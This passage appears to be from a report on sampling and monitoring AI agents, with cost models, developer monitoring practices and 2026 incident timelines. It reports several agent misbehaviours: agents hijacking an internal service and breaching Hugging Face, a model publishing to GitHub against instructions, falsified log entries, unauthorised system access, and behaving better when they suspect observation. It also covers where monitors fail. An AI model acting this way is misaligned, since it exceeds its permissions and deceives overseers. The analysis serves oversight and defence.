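| After a 30-minute pause, then at random | 37.5 minutes | 96% | 0% |
| Fully random | 60 minutes | 83% | 28% |

The last column is for a contractor who notices the checks. If he doesn't notice them, he can't tell when a pause begins or whether this hour's check has already happened. A check at a random minute of each hour then has a 31% to 33% chance of catching his 20-minute violation, no matter when he starts. That is slightly better than the fully random schedule, and the mean delay is 35 minutes instead of 60.

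The owner has good reason to check without the agent noticing. She can do this by reading a copy of the log, but if she asks for a status report, the agent knows she is checking. For deterrence, the agent needs to know that checks happen and roughly how often, but not when.

### When a known date gives better incentives

Random checks are not always a better incentive than scheduled ones. If each check reveals everything the agent has done since the last one, the agent has no safe time to neglect the work, even under a fixed schedule. Which timing requires less checking then depends on whether neglect makes the project longer or shorter.

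Suppose the owner pays a contractor by the day to find a way to link two incompatible databases. The job ends when he succeeds, so if he does nothing, he will almost certainly still be there at the next check. Checking on a fixed date is the cheapest way to make him work. Now suppose his job is to keep the web shop running. If he neglects it, the shop may collapse and end his contract before a distant check, so that check is a weak threat. Random checks work better here because the next one may always come soon.

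If evidence of neglect builds up only gradually, a second check soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, so even a random schedule should leave a gap after each check.

Regular checks also do well when the agent can report its own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an agent whose effort affects how often it falls out of compliance and how soon it returns, and who can disclose these lapses. In this model, the inspector achieves the highest possible compliance by inspecting at fixed times and suspending inspections while the agent reports a problem. For example, if the contractor tells the owner that a batch is faulty, she doesn't need to pay for a check, and can resume her schedule once he says he has repaired it.

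### How large a sample deters

The owner must also decide how many items to inspect at each check. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* (Bushman and Kanodia, 1996) examines sampling meant mainly to deter the agent rather than to find faults afterwards. It shows how to calculate the gain from a larger sample and weigh it against the cost. The best sample size is smaller when the target rates are lower.

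If the target is an error rate, a stricter target can reduce the number of records the owner has to check. Suppose a careless contractor gets 10% of the records wrong, while a careful one meets the target. If the owner demands an error rate of 5%, she has to open roughly 300 records to tell careful work from careless work with no more than a 5% risk of misjudging either. If she demands 0.1%, 29 records are enough. A careless contractor has a 95% chance of at least one error among them, while a careful one has only a 3% chance, so she can treat any error as a sign of carelessness.

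A client who checks a contractor's records to find errors needs a larger sample when errors are rarer. If 0.1% of the records are bad, she would have to open about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one. A sample large enough to keep the contractor honest may therefore be far too small to catch his accidental errors.

### When supervision makes people less willing

The inspection game assumes that people respond to checks only by comparing gains and losses. Castelfranchi and Falcone argued that surveillance can also lower a person's commitment to the task, and so reduce the reliability it is meant to protect.

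The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a related idea in a 2006 experiment. One participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require at least ten points or leave the choice free. Agents gave an average of 23 points when left free and 17.5 when the principal set the minimum, so the requirement reduced the principal's income by about a quarter. Purely selfish agents would have given more under the requirement, ten points instead of none. Many agents who gave less said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust.

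The requirement in this experiment was a rule, and the principal didn't inspect anything, so it is closer to the owner tightening her instructions than to her opening a few records. Later experiments in several countries also found that some people work less when they are controlled, but the share varied, and the results differ on whether the loss outweighs the benefits.

In the migration, the hidden cost of checking would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit. If feeling watched made the contractor deviate 30% more often, the lowest hourly cost of checks and damage in the earlier model would rise from $4 to $4.56. If the owner left him alone for the whole ten hours, the damage would average about $20 an hour. The hidden cost matters more when accidents are rare and much of the value comes from the person's goodwill, as with an experienced employee who fixes problems nobody asked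 about.

### Do penalties matter to AI agents?

All these incentives work only if the agent has something to gain or lose. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara assign preferences to their software agents. Each agent gains utility from payment, loses utility from effort, and accepts a task only if it expects at least as much utility as it would get by refusing.

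In Burnett and colleagues' model, the delegator can pay an agent according to the result, without seeing how hard it worked, or monitor its effort and pay according to what she observes. She can also rely on reputation, because an agent with a worse record has to accept less in its next deal to stay competitive. The researchers tested the model in simulations where the best type of agent succeeded about 90% of the time with high effort and 60% with low effort. They report that combining trust and control can help even if the controls are costly, but their agents responded to payment because the researchers had built them to.

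The AI agent in the migration receives no fee that the owner could reduce. Ending a bad run doesn't change the underlying model, and unless the agent keeps notes, the next run starts with no memory of the last. It is doubtful that a $90 loss matters to such an agent, so the owner has no basis for choosing a value for F in the formula.

Penalties can still influence the people behind the agent. The provider loses a customer's subscription fees if she leaves, and a contract could require it to pay for damage. She can then treat the provider as the player who gains by saving effort, for instance by testing less. One customer's check may matter more to a provider than to a contractor, because the provider's other customers all use the same model.

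Penalties also matter in training, when developers adjust the model's parameters by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. If they check a random share a of the model's attempts, a violation earns the model (1 − a)g − aF on average, as it did the contractor. Training then discourages the violation only if a is greater than g/(g + F). This doesn't require the model to want or fear anything. But if the checks have recognisable signs, training may teach the model to follow the rule only when those signs appear.

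Checks still provide information about an agent that is indifferent to them. Burnett and colleagues also calculate the value of this information. The delegator works out how much one more good or bad observation would change what she expects from the next delegation, and monitors only if that change is worth more than the cost of monitoring. The owner can do the same when deciding whether to use the agent for the next migration.

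### Do AI agents behave differently under observation?

An agent may respond to signs that it is being watched even if penalties don't deter it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and tended to misbehave less when they thought so.

This doesn't establish that checks deter AI agents. A model may behave differently in a test because it thinks the scenario is invented, not because it expects consequences, and a test differs from an owner's occasional checks of real work. The effect is also becoming harder to study, because researchers often read a model's reasoning to learn what it believes about its situation, and the newest models' reasoning reveals less about this.

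If an agent behaves better when it notices a check, the owner can't generalise from those checks to the rest of its work. Suppose she asks the agent 300 times to show her its latest step and finds no deviations. Her upper bound of 1% on the deviation rate then applies only to steps the agent knew she would see. If she instead picks 300 steps at random from the finished log and finds no deviations, the bound applies to the whole run, because the agent could not have known which steps she would read. This method reveals deviations too late to prevent harm in that run, but it gives her a better estimate of the deviation rate for the next one.

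She could also test whether a warning improves her agent's work. In a random half of the runs, she would tell the agent that she will inspect some of its steps. She would give no warning in the other half, and review all the runs in the same way, using checks the agent can't detect. If 10% of unwarned runs contain a deviation and the warning halves that share, she needs about 430 runs in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A firm with 500 migrations a year would need almost two years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

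Even a clear improvement could mean either that the agent weighs the chance of a check, as the contractor does, or that the warning works like an instruction to be careful. If agents did equally well when told she would inspect 1% of their steps and when told 50%, the second explanation would be more likely, and raising the rate of checks would not deter more violations.

Until the owner knows more, she can protect herself against both accidents and deliberate choices by the agent at little extra cost. In the cost model, regular hourly checks cost $4 an hour, including the damage they don't prevent. Checking at a random minute of each hour raises this to $4.33, because the mean delay increases from 30 to 35 minutes. Fully random checks at the same average rate would cost $6. If she checks at a random minute of each hour, an agent that responds to checks can never know that a moment is safe,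 provided it doesn't notice when she looks.

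## How are deployed AI agents monitored, and how quickly was harm noticed?

The owner of the database has time to read only a few steps an hour. A company that develops AI agents can have a second model read the records instead, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they do this with agents they run themselves. They had good reason to monitor them, because agents in their tests had broken into other organisations' computers, in one case about three months before anyone noticed.

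### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI started by monitoring the agents that write code for its own staff. In March 2026 it presented a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor reviews the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Less than 0.1% of the traffic is unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. The monitor reviews each session after it ends, so it can't prevent harm in that session. AiNews reports that OpenAI plans to block high-risk actions before they run.

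A second monitor runs while the agent works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. In one case, it was supposed to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, a messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a way to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and then did so. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. The time to damage (W) had ended when the post appeared, so the withdrawal came too late.

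OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the entire session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI might have rated it more severe if it had considered the potential harm.

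The replay covered only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, so it can't show how many unfamiliar ones the monitor would catch. OpenAI also doesn't say what share of its long-running sessions the monitor covers.

In its August technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it aims to monitor the reasoning in all workloads where a model is connected to tools. It has extended this monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. Staff should be notified within 30 minutes when the monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff day and night, and staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

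If staff only just meet both targets, about an hour passes between the monitor's finding and the pause. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. Any delay before the monitor reads the activity adds to that hour.

The March figure of more than 99.9% coverage refers only to internal coding agents. The July breach came from an evaluation, and OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on coding rather than research workloads, so this monitor did not cover the agents that caused the harm.

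### What Anthropic monitors

Anthropic also monitored its internal coding agents more closely than its evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but in general a program reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company writes, above all those run by outside organisations.

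Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is therefore an approval gate on every action, but it covers only a narrow group of deviations. A similar classifier runs in the riskier training environments. For most other internal use of its most advanced agents, Anthropic monitors the records afterwards.

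When outside organisations test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, the company also asks them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. If a run goes beyond its permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

These arrangements still depend on people taking alerts seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

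| Activity | Share covered | When the monitor reads it | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents (March) | More than 99.9% | After the session | None during the session |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model (July) | Not stated | During the session | Pauses it until the user decides |
| OpenAI's training and evaluations (August) | All tool-connected workloads, as a goal | Notification within 30 minutes of a finding, as a goal | Staff can end the experiment |
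| Anthropic's evaluations before the July disclosures | Generally a sample of unstated size | Mostly afterwards | None in an after-the-fact review |
| Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations (August) | Not stated as a percentage | Before each action runs | Blocks the action and ends the task |
| Most other internal use of Anthropic's agents (August) | "Most", without a figure | Afterwards | None during the work |

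### How often do users look?

A customer like the owner would also want to know how often other users check their agents. OpenAI gave users of its long-running model a better view of each session, but it didn't report in its July post how often users looked or how many paused sessions they resumed.

The approval figures for Claude Code given earlier don't show this either, because they record only answers to questions the agent asked.

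Even a count of interruptions would be hard to interpret. If users interrupt 5% of sessions, they may be checking every session, finding a problem in one out of 20, and catching most of the problems they could recognise. Or they may be checking only a tenth of sessions, finding a problem in half of those, and perhaps missing nine out of ten such problems overall. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to publish how many sessions users checked as well as how many they interrupted.

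### Is sampling still needed when a model reads everything?

According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months. Reading 20 million sessions at ten minutes each would take about 4,000 people working full time for those five months. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts that needed human review. That is roughly seven a day, which a small team can handle.

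A model that reads every session is therefore far better at finding suspicious ones than people who read a sample. But the company also has to find out what the model misses. LLMBase reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported themselves. This is a weak test, because employees can report only what they notice, and conspicuous deviations are also easier for the monitor to catch. Someone has to check sessions the monitor has cleared, and because there are millions of them, they can check only a sample.

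A company can combine the two by having a cheap monitor read everything, while people or a slower model review all serious alerts and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the monitor reads a million sessions and flags 1,000, of which reviewers confirm 100 as deviations. The reviewers also read 3,000 of the 999,000 cleared sessions and find one deviation. Each sampled session represents 333 cleared sessions, so the monitor missed an estimated 333 deviations. Its detection probability (q) would then be 100 out of 433, or 23%.

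However, this estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single finding. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed deviations runs from about eight to 1,850, so q could be anything from 5% to 92%.

The reviewers can estimate missed deviations better by sampling the more suspicious sessions more heavily. Suppose the monitor gives each session a suspicion score. Of the sessions it cleared, the reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious and 1,000 of the other 989,000. If they find 40 deviations in the first group, they can estimate that it contains 200, give or take 55. If they find none in the second, it could still contain almost 3,000. The method therefore works well for deviations with high suspicion scores but poorly for those with low scores. Planting known faults, as described earlier, is a better way to measure the low-scoring ones.

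OpenAI uses the first half of this arrangement for its coding agents. The monitor reads nearly everything, and people see only the interactions that appear problematic. None of the three developer documents from July and August describes human review of a random sample of cleared sessions. For evaluations, by contrast, Anthropic's automated review covered only a sample.

The closest example to the full arrangement is an investigation of the Hugging Face breach by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long. Because a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, they had AI agents read the transcripts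 and checked the results by hand where they could. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

The agents made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. Their findings were difficult to check because short excerpts made little sense out of context.

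Sampling was more useful for the narrower question of how complete the set of transcripts was. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Monitors that read everything also need the record to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small-scale and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no falsification attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

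### Three cases

Developers describe what their monitors should do when an agent deviates. Three cases from 2026 give an idea of how long it took to notice the problem in practice. The first case has two rows because two companies noticed it separately.

| Case | Start | First visible sign | Who noticed | Delay | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI | July 8 | July 8, with related signs from May | OpenAI's security tool and staff | 11 and a half days from July 8, or eight from the breach | Staff began stopping the evaluations on July 19 |
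| Hugging Face breach, at Hugging Face | July 11 | Unknown | Its own AI-assisted detection | About two to three days, exact time unknown | The company locked the agents out on July 13 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One to three months until OpenAI learned of it | Unknown |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April, for the earliest | Unknown | Anthropic, in a review begun on July 23 | About three months, for the earliest | Pause of evaluations and new monitoring |

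### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked elsewhere for ways to pass. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal software service, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

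| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advise that they need not stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the internal service, and take it offline |
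| July 7 | The evaluations resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes the breach |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises another alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach |

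A person could hardly have followed the attack step by step. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. That is roughly 160 an hour, so an owner who read five an hour would have seen 3% of them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without a warning from OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company doesn't say when it first detected the attack. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

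Hugging Face's staff then lost time because the commercial models they first tried refused to analyse the attack. The models' safety filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Staff completed the analysis within hours using an open model on the company's own computers. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an attack (r).

OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies got in touch. The later technical report shows that the discovery was indirect. The alert on July 19 concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after Hugging Face had locked out the agents attacking it. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff came across Hugging Face credentials in files the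 agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face.

OpenAI first intervened five and a half hours after the alert. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems. The company did not finish shutting down the responsible model family until July 29.

### Would more checking have stopped it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and does not describe how it tested the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the dates of its alerts also rest on the company's account.

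The claim is about covering more of the agents' activity and paging staff sooner, and neither report argues that the same staff should simply have checked more often. The agents reached the internet 76 hours before they first obtained data from a Hugging Face server. With a response time of five and a half hours, staff had to check within about 71 hours of the agents reaching the internet to respond before the agents obtained that data, so even daily checks would have been frequent enough.

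OpenAI's staff came across related activity in May, June and early July, but the evaluations continued with only a short break in July, so timing was not the main obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the technical report by saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more cautiously that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

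The formulas in earlier sections assume that a delegator who recognises a deviation will act on it. If she recognises 80% of deviations but acts on only half of those, her checks are no better than checks with a q of 0.4. OpenAI's new rule addresses this by requiring staff to pause serious cases unless they can show the alarm is false. On June 27, staff knew that agents were using a message board but saw no need to stop the run.

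A random sample of transcripts would probably have included some from the agents involved. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, about 6% of them used the message board, and a sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from those agents. But a person would have needed about 2,500 hours to read 50 transcripts of a million tokens each. A model could have read them in time, and then read the rest as well.

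### The Medicare portal

Much less is clear about the access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, which OpenAI learned of in August. Without exact dates, the delay could be from one to three months. It is also unclear who noticed the access, what the first visible sign was and whether anyone intervened while it was happening. The case shows that a developer can remain unaware of an incident for weeks, but not whether more checks would have helped.

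### Anthropic's evaluations

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation had set up the test environment incorrectly and left internet access open, although the models had been told they had none. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, summarised Anthropic's answers to earlier questions in a letter to the company. According to the letter, the first incident happened in April, and nobody detected it for about three months. OpenAI disclosed its own case on July 21, and two days later Anthropic started to go through the transcripts of its past evaluations.

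The review found the incidents within a week, so the evidence was already in the transcripts. Judging by Anthropic's own account, wider checking would probably have revealed them sooner. These incidents are a stronger argument for more checking than the Hugging Face breach, where staff had seen warning signs and let the work continue.

Anthropic doesn't say how large its samples were. Suppose each of the three incidents appeared in a single, different transcript, and Anthropic sampled 5% of all transcripts. It would have had a 14% chance of reviewing at least one of those three transcripts, and would have had to review 63% of all transcripts to raise that chance to 95%.

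Anthropic says in its later assessment of the incidents that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe either. The company has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. The new classifier may change that because it acts before an action runs. Reviewing transcripts afterwards could not have prevented the April breach, but it could have helped prevent the later ones because all three incidents had the same cause. If Anthropic had found the first incident as quickly as it did in its July review, it could have had the environment corrected before the models used it again.

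## Where does sampling fail, and what works there instead?

More checking would probably have revealed Anthropic's incidents sooner, but an owner will miss some kinds of harm however often she checks, and she needs other safeguards against them. Each safeguard has its own drawbacks, so she won't want all of them for every task.

| Why sampling fails | Example | What works instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
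| One step does irreversible harm | The agent deletes the old database | Approval gates, reversible actions, limited permissions | Delay, storage and upkeep |
| Harmless pieces add up | Ten records from every batch go to an outside service | A running total with a limit | Someone must decide in advance what to count |
| Several agents cause the harm together | Fifty agents overload one server | Monitoring of their joint activity | Every agent needs an identifier |
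| The harm lies outside the sample | The agent leaves an administrator account behind | A wider or rotating scope | More checks or longer delays |
| Nobody can stop the agent in time | The owner is on a plane when the alert arrives | An automatic stop | False alarms halt good work |
| Corrections hide the agent's decline | A second program repairs the agent's mistakes | A separate record of uncorrected work | Extra checks that repair little |

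### Harm done in a single step

Near the end of the migration, the agent deletes the old database. If the new one is incomplete, nobody can recover the missing data. The deletion takes seconds, so even frequent checks can't prevent the loss. The owner can instead require approval for the deletion, make it reversible, or give the agent an account that cannot delete anything.

If the owner is in a meeting for 40 minutes when the agent asks for approval, the migration finishes 40 minutes late. The problem grows when there are many approval gates. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine steps through and asking the overseer for a justification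 or manual intervention when uncertainty is high.

A few gates may be enough, because irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step migration would contain one or two irreversible actions. The figure is uncertain because Claude rated each call in isolation and because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

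The rating also leaves out what other programs do with the agent's work. Copying a customer's record is reversible, but the billing program then sends an invoice, which can't be taken back. Gates on the agent's own "send" and "delete" commands would not have stopped the wrong invoices, so the owner would have needed a gate on the billing run.

Users tend to give up approval gates as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study, newer users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when needed. These users have replaced gates with sampling, which makes sense for work they can undo but doesn't protect them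 from irreversible actions.

A program can operate the gate instead, as the classifier in Claude Code now does by default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or if it lacks information about the environment. For example, it may have no record that a former supplier can still open a folder. It can also raise false alarms and slightly increase cost and delay. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of this mode deliver about 25% more code changes. This suggests roughly how much manual approval slows work, although more productive programmers may also be more likely to use the mode.

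The owner can make the deletion reversible by having the agent rename the old database and keep it for 30 days. If her staff look for missing data once a week and find it 80% of the time, four independent checks will all miss it in 0.16% of cases. She estimated a 0.5% chance of a $100,000 loss, so the average loss falls from $500 to 80 cents, which justifies spending $50 on storage. But this leaves a second copy of every customer's data for another month, and someone could steal it. Other actions can't be made reversible. The agent can hold an e-mail in the outbox for ten minutes, but nobody can reliably recall it after that.

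Limited permissions work even when nobody is watching the agent. If the agent's account can read the old database but not change it, a wrong deletion command fails. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and, for high-stakes work, having those permissions expire when the task ends. They would limit both which data the agent can access and what it can do with that data, for instance by letting it read certain rows but not change them.

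Permissions need upkeep, however. Anthropic describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. An owner who leaves the method to the agent also can't foresee everything it will need. If the disk fills up and the agent isn't allowed to delete its own temporary tables, it has to wait for the owner. In Anthropic's study, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access.

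### Harmless pieces that add up

Suppose the owner lets the agent send a few records to an outside service when it needs help with an odd address. The agent sends ten from each of the 160 batches, and by evening the service has the addresses of 1,600 customers. The owner sees only ten records in any batch she checks, along with a sensible reason for sending them.

She could have discovered the problem by estimating the total from a sample. If she had opened 20 batches and found that the agent sent ten records from each, she could have estimated 1,600 records across all 160 batches. But she would have had to think of doing this, and the estimate is poor if a few batches account for most of the total. If the agent had sent all 1,600 records from two batches, a random sample of 20 would have had a 76% chance of missing both.

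A program can keep a running total of every record that leaves the company and block further transfers once the total reaches 200, which happens after the 20th batch. This works regardless of which batches she opens, and it needs hardly any computing power. However, someone has to decide in advance what to count and where to set the limit. A limit of 200 may block a transfer that the agent has good reason to make, while a limit of 2,000 would have had no effect here. They also have to decide when the count restarts. If it restarts with every run, an agent that starts a new run each morning can send 200 records a day.

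Some harm builds up over years and has no obvious limit. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that screens applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decisions and analyses how the new employees perform. Each rejection may look reasonable, and a bias may become apparent only across many decisions. If the agent invites 50% of one group to interview and 40% of an equally qualified group, the company would need results for about 380 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The paper adds that logs may have to be kept after the agent is replaced, and that investigators may need to combine them with its replacement's logs.

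The model's provider can't always keep such a cumulative record. In February 2026, Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests on its public interface into sessions, so it had to analyse each action there in isolation. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own product. An owner who builds her agent on such an interface should therefore keep the running totals herself.

### Harm spread over several agents

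A limit on each agent may not be enough when many agents work at once. Suppose a firm runs 50 migrations on one server, and each agent needs 3% of the server's capacity. Together they need 150%, so the server fails even though each agent's log looks normal. The firm could limit each agent to 2%, but then 80% of the server would be idle whenever only ten agents were working. If the firm instead limited their total use, those ten could use 10% each, and a program would slow them down only if the total got too high.

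Agents can also cause harm by reacting to one another. Chan and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. Someone sampling one program's trades might have seen only sensible reactions to a falling market.

Chan and colleagues propose monitoring the joint activity of agents in real time. Each agent would attach an identifier to its requests, so that a bank or database could tell which agent it was dealing with. A monitor would use the identifiers to track which agents interacted, and raise an alarm when some measure of their joint activity passed a threshold. For agents that set prices, the measure might be how closely their prices move together, which can be a sign of collusion. If an agent made unusually large transactions or ran many sub-agents, the provider could pause it until the user explicitly approved,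 much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud.

Such a monitor would also react to harmless coincidences. Fifty agents that all start at eight o'clock will read from the database at the same time, and shops often raise their prices together because a supplier has raised its own. The method also needs identifiers on most of the agents involved, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them off. Chan and colleagues did not test these measures and present them as options that need more research.

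Developers have since built related tools. For its study of tool calls, Anthropic grouped similar actions from thousands of customers and calculated the average risk and autonomy of each group. This gives an overview of many agents, but it cannot show which agents acted together. Anthropic also used it for research, not to raise alarms. The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 mostly check one session or action at a time. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators used the transcripts to work out how the agents had cooperated.

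### Harm outside the sample

Suppose the agent creates a second administrator account at step 30 to speed up the copying and never removes it, and months later someone guesses the password. The owner can't find the account by checking customer records, because it doesn't appear in any of them. Her hourly reading of the log covers steps 16 to 20 and then 36 to 40, so she misses the step that created it.

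To widen her scope, she can list everything the agent can reach. Suppose the list has eight places besides the customer records, including user accounts, scheduled programs, shared folders and outgoing mail. At $2 a check, inspecting all eight every hour would cost $16 an hour. Inspecting one place an hour in rotation costs $2, and her nine checks between nine and five cover the whole list. But a lasting fault then goes unnoticed for four hours on average instead of 30 minutes, so she should still do hourly checks of any place where harm spreads quickly.

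If the agent might respond to a predictable order, she can shuffle the list. She shouldn't pick a place at random each hour without crossing off the ones she has checked, because she would have a 30% chance of never looking at the user accounts that day.

She can rotate only through places she has thought of. Limited permissions help here too, since she can cross off user accounts if the agent's own account can't create any. She should also go through the list again after the agent has finished, because a forgotten account may do no harm until then.

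### When privacy limits the sample

The owner may not be allowed to look everywhere the agent can, such as in shared folders that might contain personnel files. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's log may count as personal data if the agent works with files that identify people. As people delegate more of their activities, information about their agents comes close to information about the people themselves, and a government or provider could misuse it for surveillance.

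Some providers promise business customers that they won't store a model's inputs or outputs. They can still monitor activity in real time, just as a messaging service can delete harmful content without keeping a copy of the chat. But nobody can later draw a sample or reconstruct how the harm built up. According to Chan and colleagues, Google's version of this promise still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. If a leak lasted a week, such a log would show only the last three days.

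Chan and colleagues suggest giving reviewers no more access than they need. A reviewer might see only totals, records without names, or complete records, and might have to give a compelling reason for each request. The access needed depends on the fault. If the owner hid names and e-mail addresses from an outside reviewer, the reviewer could see that every invoice field was filled in, but not that some contained a former contact's address. A program could compare each invoice address with the current contact's and report only the number of mismatches. This would reveal the fault without showing anyone's address, but someone would have to know beforehand which fields to compare.

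Privacy can also prevent people from checking an automated monitor. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, Claude made all the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they could not check a random sample of customers' calls themselves. They compared Claude's judgements with internal data where they could.

### Faults that nobody can stop in time

Suppose a monitoring program detects the wrong invoice addresses at noon and messages the owner, but she is on a plane until three. Detection has worked, but the invoices still go out at half past one.

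An automatic stop can reduce the response time from hours to seconds. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers", which immediately cancel an agent's access rights, and any rights it has passed on to others, if a program flags suspicious behaviour or the agent's reputation score suddenly drops.

False alarms cost more when they stop the agent without a person reviewing them first. The monitor in the earlier example raised 100 false alarms and nine real ones in 10,000 checks. If each needless stop costs $20 in lost work, the false alarms cost $2,000. To make up for this, each of the nine real stops has to prevent at least $222 more damage than a person responding later would have prevented.

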